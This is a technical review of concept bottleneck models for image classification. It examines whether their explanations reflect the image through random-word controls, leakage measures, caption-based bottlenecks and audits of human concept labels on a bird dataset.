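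Even with λ at 1, some explanations describe the class more than the image. For example, "a hammock" was among the top concepts for a photograph of the sea with no hammock in it. The phrase is related to the word "sea", so the product can be fairly large even if the image's score for the phrase is modest.

Neither method needs labelled images of the classes, but both need the class names and CLIP. EZPC also needs unlabelled training images and a concept list. Ozdemir and colleagues used the lists that GPT-3 had written for Label-free CBM from each dataset's class names. The names of the held-out classes therefore helped determine the concepts, even though no images of those classes appeared in training.

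### Replacing CLIP with the classifier's own predictions

Moayeri and colleagues explain an existing image classifier by translating its features into CLIP's space. Sammani and colleagues argue that this in practice explains CLIP rather than the classifier, and that it ignores the classifier's own output. Their alternative, TextUnlock, uses an ordinary sentence encoder trained on more than a billion pairs of texts and no images.

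TextUnlock keeps the classifier and the sentence encoder frozen. It encodes "an image of a {class}" for each class name, which gives text vectors u_1, …, u_K. A small network then maps the classifier's features to a vector f̃ in the same space. If o_k is the probability that the original classifier gives to class k, and s_k is the cosine similarity between f̃ and u_k, the loss for one image is

−Σ_k o_k log [ exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j) ].

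The training targets are the classifier's own probabilities, so training needs images but not their labels. Once the small network is trained, the sentence encoder can embed any word, and the cosine similarity between that embedding and f̃ serves as a concept score.

Sammani and colleagues applied this to 40 ImageNet classifiers, and accuracy fell by only about 0.2 points on average. ResNet-50 went from 76.1% to 75.8%. The mapped version usually picks the right class about as often as the original, but that doesn't mean it reproduces the whole distribution. The published formula can't reproduce a confident prediction, because cosines lie between −1 and 1 and the formula has no scale factor like CLIP's. With 1,000 classes, no class can get a probability above about 0.7%. The small network can learn which classes the classifier ranks highest, but not how confident it is, unless the actual code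 adds a scale.

A more serious problem is that the concept scores may reflect an image's class rather than the concepts visible in it. Training uses only class names. A zebra image scores high for "striped" because it lands near "zebra", which the sentence encoder places near "striped". The image might score much the same if the stripes were hidden. The loss also closely resembles the class-name training that Moayeri and colleagues tried, which did worse than regression when the concepts were unrelated to the classes. Some evidence suggests that the mapped features contain more than the class. Sammani and colleagues used them to guide a language model that captioned everyday photographs, and the captions beat those from two earlier CLIP-based methods on two standard measures, though not on two others.

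Their bottleneck, U-F²-CBM, needs no further training. The concept scores are the similarities between f̃ and a list of words. The weight connecting a word to a class is the similarity between the word's text vector and the class name's. If the rows of C are the word vectors, the total for class k is

(C f̃) · (C u_k) = f̃ · (Cᵀ C) u_k.

The concept list contains the 20,000 most common English words, excluding class names, their component words, their synonyms and closely related categories. For "tiger shark", this removes "tiger", "shark", "fish" and "animal".

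On ImageNet, the bottleneck reached 73.9% accuracy with ResNet-50 and 86.4% with the best classifier, a ConvNeXt V2 that scores 87.5% on its own. With ResNet-50 networks it beat Discover-then-Name by one point, but with ViT-B/16 it was slightly behind (79.3% compared with 79.5%), so the results only partly support Sammani and colleagues' claim that it beats supervised bottlenecks based on CLIP. The comparison also favours their method because their classifiers, unlike CLIP's encoders, had learned ImageNet's classes from labelled images. A fairer comparison is with Label-free CBM on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which reached 74.1% with a dense final layer like that of U-F²-CBM. The bottleneck is unsupervised only in that building it requires no labels beyond those used to train the classifier.

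The formula for U-F²-CBM has the same form as EZPC's, with Cᵀ in place of A, and the same consequence. The text space has only 384 dimensions, so if the 20,000 word vectors pointed in random directions, CᵀC would be roughly a multiple of the identity matrix, and the bottleneck would rank classes much as the mapped classifier does. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the words explain the predictions.

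With four classifiers, Sammani and colleagues found that the general word list gave accuracy 2.3 to 2.9 points higher than concepts from a language model. They attribute the difference to false associations in the language model's lists, but length could also explain it. A longer list can bring CᵀC closer to the identity matrix, and GPT-3's list for ImageNet has fewer than 5,000 entries.

The general list also gave worse explanations in some cases. ImageNet has a class called "drake", a male duck, but the sentence encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician. The top concepts for the bird therefore included "Rihanna" and "lyric" as well as "duck". For the African grey, a parrot, they included "Tanzania" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues report that this problem is much less severe with the list written for ImageNet. They also note that the wrong associations account for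 only about 0.01% of the total for the class. But with close to 20,000 concepts, the average share is about 0.005%. If "Rihanna" can rank near the top with such a small contribution, the correct concepts beside it probably explain very little of the prediction either.

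## Does the prediction depend on what the concepts mean?

A bottleneck can be accurate even when its concept names have nothing to do with the images. U-F²-CBM and EZPC can rank the classes much as the underlying model does, almost regardless of which concept phrases they use. A related problem affects most bottlenecks that compute concept scores with a linear map. The simplest test is to replace the concept list with random words and see how far accuracy falls.

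### Two linear layers make one

Suppose a frozen encoder turns an image into d features, z. A matrix W_c with one row per concept turns the features into k concept scores, and a second matrix W_f turns the scores into one logit per class:

c = W_c z,  logits = W_f c = (W_f W_c) z

The product W_f W_c is a single matrix, so the whole model is one linear classifier on the features. Each class's weights on the features are a weighted sum of the rows of W_c. If d of those rows are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, such sums can produce any list of d weights. For a linear probe with weights W_t, setting

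W_f = W_t (W_cᵀ W_c)⁻¹ W_cᵀ

gives W_f W_c = W_t, an exact copy of the probe. The names of the concepts appear nowhere in this calculation.

In an invented example with two features, a probe gives a class the weights (2, 3). The random strings "qkfns" and "cygmao" have the concept directions (1, 0) and (1, 1). Weights of −1 and 3 on the two concept scores reproduce the probe, because −1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (2, 3). The explanation would list "cygmao" as evidence for the class and "qkfns" as evidence against it.

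Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. They point out that it affects Label-free CBM, post-hoc CBM and VLG-CBM, which all have linear concept layers.

Having fewer than d independent directions does restrict the classifier, because W_f can't use any part of the features outside their span. But this may reduce accuracy only slightly. A prediction depends only on differences between logits, so a probe for ten classes needs just nine directions. Random phrases are unlikely to supply exactly those nine, but features also tend to vary mostly within a subspace of fewer than d dimensions. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* proves that if the features lie exactly in a subspace of m dimensions, m random directions are enough to recover the features and therefore the original classifier's output. The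 proof holds even if an invertible function such as tanh distorts every score, provided the final classifier is flexible enough to undo the distortion.

Cosine similarity divides all of an image's scores by the same positive number, the length of the image vector. Without a bias, this leaves the ranking of the classes the same as in the linear case. With a bias, the length acts as one extra feature. Standardising each concept's scores over the training images changes even less, since W_f and the bias can absorb it.

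Sparsity matters more, because an exact copy of a probe usually needs a non-zero weight on nearly every concept. If each class may use only five concepts, its weights must be a combination of five rows, and five random directions rarely combine into a good classifier. A long list of concepts weakens this protection somewhat, because training can pick the five most useful rows from thousands.

### How many random phrases are enough?

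In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) measured this on CIFAR-10 with a CLIP model that has 512 features. They made phrases from one to five random dictionary words, used CLIP to score the images against each phrase, and trained a linear layer on the scores.

| Random phrases | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 63.5 |
| 16 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 84.0 |
| 64 | 89.8 |
| 128 | 91.3 |
| 512 | 92.6 |

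Guessing would get 10% accuracy, and a linear probe got 94.6%. Algebraically, 512 independent phrases can match the probe exactly. The remaining two-point gap may exist because CLIP's text vectors overlap heavily, so an exact match would need very large weights that ordinary training doesn't reach.

They also compared random phrases with the concepts from LaBo, using equally long lists. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

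| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo concepts | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 75.3 |
| Human actions | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 95.0 |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 71.7 |

Sensible concepts added less than three points on the three datasets of everyday objects, but 13 points on birds. Bird species differ in small details that probably account for little of the variation in CLIP's features, so random directions are more likely to miss them.

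The RIVAL10 bottleneck of Moayeri and colleagues used 28 attribute names to sort photographs into ten classes with 93.8% accuracy. Its aligned features have 512 dimensions, so 28 directions can't reproduce an arbitrary probe. Even so, on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, including trucks and ships, 16 random phrases gave 72% accuracy and 32 gave 84%. Random words might do better still on RIVAL10, because its photographs are much sharper and the ResNet-50 had already learned ImageNet's classes from labels, but the paper reports no random-word control. If 28 random words reached 90%, for example, the attribute names would account for less than four points of the accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues also compared the scores with human attribute labels, which is much better evidence that the names mean something than the 93.8% accuracy is.

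### Roman law and random letters

Tapli and colleagues ran the control on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with a ResNet-50 as the encoder. They used three lists: the concepts GPT-3 had written for Label-free CBM, terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio", and 2,500 strings of random letters. An image-text model called SAIL scored each image against every entry, and the concept layer learned to predict those scores from the ResNet's features. With a linear concept layer, the bottleneck classified over 85% of images correctly with either the Roman law terms or the random strings, compared with 91.3% for a linear probe.

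Their remedy is a concept layer with a non-linear step in the middle:

c = W₂ max(0, W₁ z)

This layer also learns to reproduce SAIL's scores. With an irrelevant list, accuracy then dropped by about 25 points and varied much more between training runs. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the non-linear step forces predictions to go through the concepts.

The algebra supports a weaker claim. The logits are now W_f W₂ max(0, W₁ z), and W_f W₂ is again a single matrix. The model is therefore a linear classifier on the hidden units, max(0, W₁ z), and with enough independent concepts W_f can produce any such classifier, whatever the concepts are called. The names matter only because the hidden units were trained to predict scores for the named concepts. Units trained to predict a score for "mancipatio" presumably keep less of the information that distinguishes one kind of object from another, but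 they still keep a lot. Accuracy was 85.6% with relevant concepts, so a drop of 25 points leaves roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing.

The non-linear step also costs accuracy when the concepts are relevant. To recover some of it, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, with the linear probe as the teacher. The final layer minimises

α (class loss + sparsity penalty) + β T² (mismatch with the probe's outputs).

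The temperature T divides both models' logits before the comparison, which gives more weight to the less likely classes. Distillation raised accuracy from 88.0% to 90.4% for the linear version and from 82.3% to 85.6% for the non-linear one.

The probe, however, uses every feature and no concepts. Training a bottleneck to match it rewards any distinction that gets through the bottleneck, including those that no listed concept describes. Tapli and colleagues accept that distilled models still need checking for leakage. The model that lost 25 points was distilled, so distillation doesn't make the words irrelevant. But they don't report the same test without distillation, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining 60% is due to distillation.

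They also propose a way to judge a list before training anything. For each image, they take the 100 highest standardised concept scores, convert them into fractions p_i that add up to 1 with a softmax, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i.

The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out, and reaches its maximum of ln 100 ≈ 4.61 when all 100 score the same. On ImageNet100 with SAIL, the average entropy was 3.66 for the relevant list, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. These values correspond to about 39, 90 and 96 equally weighted concepts.

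With CLIP the difference nearly disappears (4.479 for relevant concepts and 4.480 for Roman law). On bird photographs, the human-written bird attributes had a higher entropy with CLIP than Roman law did (4.456 compared with 4.422), although relevant concepts should have the lower entropy. Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as consistent across models, but their own CLIP results contradict this. Even with SAIL, low entropy shows only that some concepts stand out for an image, and those could be the wrong concepts.

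The measure also worked poorly for cleaning up a mixed list. Tapli and colleagues added random words to a list of bird attributes until a quarter of the list was random, then removed entries to lower the entropy. Only 17.9% of the removed entries were random words. They report 13.7% for removing entries at random, which is odd because that should average 25%.

### Concept labels that give away the class

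In VLG-CBM, the concept labels carry class information because the detector checks each image only for its own class's concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tested the effect of this by replacing every concept with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". The word "bird" was included so that the detector would sometimes find a match. On the bird photographs, the resulting model came close to the original network's accuracy of 76.7% while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

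If "bird pizza" is on the list only for painted buntings, the concept layer learns to recognise painted buntings under the label "bird pizza". A strict limit on the number of concepts doesn't help, because one such concept is enough to identify the class.

When the detector instead checked every image for every concept, accuracy fell for both real and random concepts. Real concepts did slightly better than random ones when the model used few concepts, reaching 69.1% with about five per prediction. Class information in the labels may therefore account for much of the high accuracy that Srivastava and colleagues reported for VLG-CBM with five concepts per class. Checking every image for every concept also takes far more computing, roughly 300 days on one graphics processor for ImageNet.

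### Limiting the number of concepts

For models whose concept labels don't depend on the class, a limit does help. Wang and Paschke used 60 random phrases as concepts and got about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. As they increased a penalty on the final layer's weights, accuracy fell to 70% and then to below 40%. A bottleneck with concepts from ConceptNet kept 85.9% accuracy with five effective concepts per class and 84.4% with three. The two experiments used slightly different penalties, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

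The usual limit, on the average number of non-zero weights per class (NEC), becomes very restrictive when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. A class can need more variety than that. For example, ImageNet's pineapple images include peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field, which share few visible features.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* therefore counts contributions instead of weights. For one image and one class, the contribution of concept i is u_i = |w_i c_i|. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose contributions add up to at least a fraction τ of the total, averaged over images and classes. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.7 and 0.3, the total is 10. With τ = 0.95, the contributions must reach 9.5, so the count is three, because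 the first two add up to 9 and the first three to 9.7. The model can then keep a large vocabulary as long as each prediction needs only a small part of it. With τ = 1, NCC is in practice the same as NEC.

The same paper tested its own bottleneck, which gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder and has GPT-4.1 name and label them. Real concepts clearly beat random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two performed similarly at about 10 and above. Even under the tighter limits, random words did far better than chance. An accuracy figure at a given limit is therefore hard to interpret without the random-word figure at the same limit.

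Wang and Paschke's own model restricts the concepts by arranging the classes in a tree, which might separate animals from vehicles at the top and cats from dogs lower down. Each branching point has a short list of concepts, and the probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities leading to it, times a learned correction. On CIFAR-10, the model used about seven effective concepts per class and reached 91.6% accuracy with real concepts and 76.5% with random phrases. This gap of 15 points compares with about two for an ordinary bottleneck using LaBo's concepts.

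Some of its explanations are still strange. For a picture of a clean and jerk, a weightlifting movement, the concepts on the path to the correct answer included "child-sized cleaning tool". The language model probably wrote this concept because the class name contains the word "clean".

### What counts as leakage

These failures are usually called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C_i be the true label for concept i, Ĉ_i the model's score for it, and Y the class. There are two forms:

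- **Task leakage:** I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y). The score reveals more about the class than the true label does.
- **Inter-concept leakage:** I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j). The score for one concept reveals more about another concept than its true label does.

For example, zebras and tigers are both striped, so the true label for "striped" is the same for both. A model's score for "striped" can still be used to tell them apart if it is always close to 0.9 for zebras and 0.8 for tigers.

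Researchers demonstrated this in 2021 with models trained on human concept labels. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a score, and found that accurate concept predictors also relied on parts of the image unrelated to the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes their set-up, in which the only concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4". True labels for these concepts identify 3s and 4s, but leave the model to guess on the other eight digits. Half of those are odd, so the best possible accuracy is about 60% if all digits are equally common. Accuracy was high when the classifier used the model's continuous scores instead. A 7 and an 8 are both "not a 3", but the model gives them slightly different probabilities of being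 a 3, and the final classifier can use the difference.

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the final layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to limit the information that gets through. Rounding usually lowers accuracy, and it doesn't rule out leakage. Twenty-eight yes-or-no answers have more than 268 million combinations, far more than are needed to encode ten classes.

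The definitions also depend on trustworthy concept labels. If someone treated VLG-CBM's machine-made labels as the truth, the "bird pizza" model might show almost no task leakage, because the labels already contain the class. A low value can also mislead when a model bypasses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model scores near zero on both forms of leakage because it predicts the class from the image instead.

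*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests the prediction more directly with a control that shuffles the concept labels among the training images. The shuffled labels have no connection to what the images show, so a model that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance. Label-free CBM fails the paper's leakage tests badly because its final layer uses class information contained in the continuous scores.

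### Can leakage be useful?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model whose list lacks "scales" can't reliably identify reptiles unless it gets that information some other way.

For example, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the bird photographs using only 22 concepts. A bottleneck with very little leakage got 47.6% of the species right. A hybrid model, with 500 unnamed units next to the 22 concept scores, got 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.939 for the bottleneck and 0.937 for the hybrid.

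The usual objection to such hybrids is that correcting a concept such as "black wings" has no effect if the unnamed units already determine the species. To address this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an extra training loss, the class loss computed after replacing every concept score with its true value. This trains the final layer to respond to correct concepts and leaves the unnamed units to supply whatever information the concepts lack. With a large weight on this loss, correcting concepts improved the hybrid's predictions, which it had not done before.

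The hybrid's final layer also used the concepts in a similar way to the low-leakage model's. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same in both models. The overlap was 4.5 between two training runs of the low-leakage model, and 2.0 between the low-leakage model and a hybrid trained without the extra loss. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this kind of leakage benign. The missing class information reaches the final layer, but information about a named concept stays in the part that a user can change.

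The experiment shows that a model can leak and still respond properly to corrections. It is less convincing as evidence about explanations. The hybrid's 26-point lead comes from information that its 22 concepts don't supply, and comparing the five largest weights doesn't measure the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when the concept list is incomplete. It's true that such a model can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but the low-leakage model's own predictions, right or wrong, follow almost entirely from its concepts, so a user can check the predictions against them.

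The extra loss also needs true concept labels for the training images, which the bottlenecks built from text don't have. CLIP scores or detector labels could replace them, but the model would then also learn to respond to mistakes in those scores or labels. In a random-word bottleneck, the leaked information is in the named scores themselves, whereas unnamed units, like the residual in post-hoc CBM, at least let a user see how much of a prediction has no explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga also leaves open the concern that leaky models may learn shortcuts that fail on new data, calling it legitimate but not specific to concept-based models.

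### Captions as a bottleneck

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replace the concept scores with ordinary text, and describe the result as "leakage-free" by construction. Their model, CaBM, works as follows:

1. Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images and writes text, produces several captions for each image, usually five. The prompt asks for visible attributes such as colour, shape and texture, and discourages naming the class.
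2. A filter replaces any remaining class names and group names with a neutral phrase such as "the object".
3. RoBERTa, a text classifier, learns to predict the class from the captions. For a new image, it averages its logits over the captions.

CaBM got 96.4% on CIFAR-10, 76.9% on birds and 73.9% on ImageNet. Cagliyan and colleagues find its concepts by deleting phrases from the captions and measuring how far the logit of the correct class falls.

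The design prevents some ways of predicting the class without relying on what the concepts mean. The classifier never receives pixels or image features, so it can't learn a linear probe on them. Qwen3-VL stays frozen, so training on the task can't cause it to put hidden class information in its captions.

But captions can carry class information without such training. Qwen3-VL may well recognise a northern cardinal, and the prompt is only an instruction not to name it. It could then mention a crest because cardinals have crests, even if a branch hides the crest in this photograph. It could also tend to use certain words or list details in a certain order for some species. RoBERTa can learn any of these patterns, and the filter removes only the names on its list. This would be leakage under the definition above, because the caption would reveal more about the class than a true description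 of the visible attributes does.

Cagliyan and colleagues tested faithfulness by editing captions. They took test images from the 20 classes that CaBM most often got wrong, and added the top phrase for the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points, for example from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds. This shows that the classifier responds to its text. The test gives little evidence about leakage, because they had ranked the phrases by how strongly each one supports the class, and a phrase that worked as a code word for a species would have raised accuracy just as well.

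Replacing VLG-CBM's original concept list with CaBM's raised accuracy on birds from 75.8% to 76.3% with five concepts per class. But VLG-CBM comes close to its full accuracy on birds even with phrases like "bird pizza", so this comparison is little help in distinguishing a good list from a bad one.

Two other tests would be more informative. One is to reword the captions without changing their meaning; a classifier that relies on the meaning should lose little accuracy. The other is to cover the bird's head in the photographs and count how often the captions still describe its beak.

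## Do the concept scores match what is in the image?

A classifier can depend on its concept scores even when they measure the wrong thing. Suppose a bottleneck's score for "yellow bill" rises with the amount of yellow on the bird's head. The prediction still depends on that score, and replacing the concept list with random words might well lower accuracy. But a user who corrects the score after looking at the bill would change a number that the classifier has learned to use as evidence about the head. Finding such errors requires comparing the scores with the images, usually using human concept labels.

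### Machine labels against human labels

Debole and colleagues made this comparison on three datasets that come with human concept labels. They gave every method the dataset's own list of concepts, so a badly written list couldn't cause a poor result.

- **Shapes3d** has computer-drawn scenes with one object each. Its 42 concepts are the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size and shape. The task is to say whether the object is a red pill.
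- **CelebA** has photographs of celebrities and 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses". The task is to predict the gender recorded for the person.
- **The bird photographs** have the 112 concepts that Koh and colleagues selected.

CLIP, Grounding DINO (an object detector) and LLaVA (a model that answers questions about images) labelled the training images. In the table, precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that match the human labels, and recall is the share of the human "present" labels that the model also gives. Both are averages over concepts.

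| Model | Shapes3d precision | Shapes3d recall | CelebA precision | CelebA recall | Birds precision | Birds recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The Shapes3d results are surprisingly bad for such simple concepts. Every image has exactly five of the 42 concepts (one floor colour, one wall colour and so on), so labelling at random would give an average precision of 5/42, or about 0.12. LLaVA scored barely higher. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings differ too much from the photographs these models were trained on, since the training data must have included words like "red" and "sphere" many times.

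Parts of the set-up also helped the models. The prompt for LLaVA gave the class of each image before asking about a concept, so on the birds LLaVA could answer from facts it had learned about the species. CLIP produces similarities, so Debole and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each concept to convert them into yes-or-no answers. That step needs labelled examples, which someone building a bottleneck from text alone wouldn't have.

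### Good predictions from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on the same concept lists. The next table gives two figures for each dataset. The first is the F1 score of the class predictions, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The second measures how well the concept scores rank images with a concept above images without it.

| Bottleneck | Shapes3d class / concepts | CelebA class / concepts | Birds class / concepts |
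|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Trained on LLaVA's labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The paper defines the concept figures as ordinary AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5. An average of 0.17 over 42 concepts would then mean that the scores rank images mostly backwards, which seems unlikely. The paper describes no rescaling that would explain such a low value. It is therefore safer to use the figures to compare models on one dataset than to treat them as absolute values.

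On the birds, Label-free CBM predicted species about as well as the bottleneck trained on human labels (0.68 compared with 0.69), but its concept scores were far worse. On CelebA, all the bottlenecks built with machine labels matched or beat the one built with human labels at prediction, but all had worse concept scores. Every model except LaBo used an encoder already trained on the same 200 bird species, which explains some of the success on birds.

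A second measure, disentanglement, checks whether each score is about one concept only. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns to predict the true concept labels from all the scores. Let P_ij be the share of score i's usefulness that goes towards predicting concept j, so that the shares for each score add up to 1. With k concepts,

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij.

A concept score gets 1 if it helps predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally useful for predicting all of them. With four concepts, a score split evenly between two gets 0.5. On the birds, the weighted average was 0.75 with human labels, 0.60 for VLG-CBM and 0.19 for Label-free CBM. Real concepts are themselves related (bald men may be more likely to have beards), so Debole and colleagues also measured how much the relations among the scores differ from those among the true labels. The bird models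 ranked in much the same order on this measure.

### What CLIP does with an expert's list

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* examines CLIP's scores more closely, again with expert-chosen concepts. On the bird images, a bottleneck using these scores classified 75.8% of images correctly, but its concept accuracy was 24.4%. On a dataset of animals with 85 attributes, the figures were 90.1% and 49.0%. Concept accuracy here is probably stricter than the share of correct yes-or-no answers, because most bird attributes are absent from most images and answering "absent" every time would score well above 24%.

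CLIP commonly mistook a bird's main colour for the colour of its other parts, so a mostly red bird with black wings could score high for red wings. CLIP learned from images paired with captions that describe the whole image, where recognising "red" and "bird" is often enough, and it is much less reliable at identifying which part is red.

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a partial remedy that needs a few concept labels per class. A small linear layer adds a correction to each of CLIP's scores. The layer learns from the labelled images and from a loss that makes scores similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. Concept accuracy on the birds rose from 24.4% to 63.5%, while class accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 81.5%. On white blood cells, where pathologists had defined the attributes, attribute accuracy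 rose from 42.6% to 64.2%. The risk of the extra loss is that it rewards giving every cardinal the same score for "red legs", even when a branch hides the legs.

Some concepts listed by a language model can't be scored correctly from an image. Debole and colleagues looked through the bird concepts that remained after each method's own filtering. Label-free CBM had kept "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", and LaBo had kept "series of high, piping notes". VLG-CBM uses a detector to filter out concepts that aren't visible, but it had kept "a loud caw", presumably because the detector had drawn a box around something, perhaps the bird.

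### The human labels have problems too

All of these comparisons assume that the human labels are correct. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) checked how well this assumption holds for the bird photographs. They compared the original per-image labels with the class-level labels that most researchers use, which Koh and colleagues produced by majority vote.

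The two sets agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain about raises agreement to just 84%, so careless guessing isn't the main reason for the mismatch. Sometimes the pose hides a part, such as the legs, that the class-level label still describes. More often, in about 65% of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the vote had removed, for example because only the males of the species have it. The workers also made mistakes, sometimes describing a body and tail when the photograph showed only a head.

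If the workers were mostly right, a model that judged each photograph by what it shows would match the class-level labels about 82% of the time. The standard bottleneck in the audit matched them 95% of the time, so it must have predicted what is typical of the species, whether or not it was visible. The 3% concept error that Koh and colleagues reported is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the concept scores match what is in the image.

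It also casts doubt on Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 on the birds, assuming that Debole and colleagues used the class-level labels, as their 112 concepts and data split suggest. In roughly 12% of all pairs, a worker marked a concept as present when the class-level label was "absent". The workers' overall precision against those labels is therefore at most about 0.88, and probably much lower, since they marked only a minority of concepts as present. A detector that scores 0.97 probably had some information about the class, which VLG-CBM's usual class-by-class checking would supply.

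Saralajew and colleagues next tested how well species can be predicted from the concepts alone. They trained several classifiers on the true concept labels for each image, without the photographs, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. Bottlenecks normally get over 70%. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because the labels are noisy and yes-or-no answers leave out useful detail, such as how curved a bill is. Still, the gap is large enough to question where the bottlenecks' extra accuracy comes from.

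### Restricting what each score can see

To find out, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that compute each concept score from limited parts of the image. The encoder produces a feature vector z_i(u, v) for concept i at each position (u, v). The score is the best match anywhere in the image with a learned concept vector p_i:

s_i = max over (u, v) of cos(z_i(u, v), p_i)

The features at one position can depend on nearly the whole image in an ordinary ResNet-50, but only on a small square patch in a BagNet. After training each model on the class-level concept labels, Saralajew and colleagues froze its concept scores and fitted a linear classifier to them to test how well they predicted the species.

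| Encoder | Patch width (pixels) | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by only five points but species accuracy by 29 points, to near the 37.5% achievable from the true concepts. Much of the species information in the ResNet's scores must therefore have come from outside the patch that best showed the concept. The comparison is imperfect because the encoders differ in other ways and a small patch also excludes legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing. Training the BagNet-33 model on species labels at the same time raised species accuracy to 55% and lowered concept accuracy to 71%.

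Patches also show where a score comes from. For each concept that was present and correctly predicted, Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the best-matching patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in an image 224 pixels wide. With class-level labels, the patch was that close for 80% of head and bill concepts, but for only 18% of body concepts, 21% of wing concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model mostly relied on the head, which makes sense because a bird's head often identifies its species, and under class-level labels the species determines every concept. Per-image labels raised the figures to 46% for bodies and 39% for wings, but only 8% for tails.

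So human labels don't guarantee that a score reflects the right evidence. Labels that are the same for every image of a class can even encourage a model to use the wrong evidence. Random label errors can instead make the model much worse at identifying the class. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the bird concept labels at random. Species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 4.0%, but average concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%. That average understates the damage to some concepts, since accuracy was about 40% on the worst-affected quarter and nearly 99% on the rest. Class-level labels don't cause such a collapse, probably because their errors repeat across a whole species and so still help to identify it.

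### Hiding the evidence

A more direct test, which works on any bottleneck, is to cover or blur the part of the image that a concept refers to and measure how far the concept's score falls, then do the same with a random area. If the score for a bird's bill depends on the bill, blurring the bill should lower it much more than blurring a random area does.

Saralajew and colleagues ran this test on the BagNet-33 model and on a concept embedding model, a popular design that gives each concept a vector as well as a score and predicts the class from the vectors. In the embedding model, where scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the part a concept describes lowered its score by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, even though the concept scores a user would see barely changed.

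Blurring the part that a concept describes lowered its BagNet-33 score, which runs from −1 to 1, by 0.437, or 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. Most of the drop came from the head, where blurring lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755. Blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

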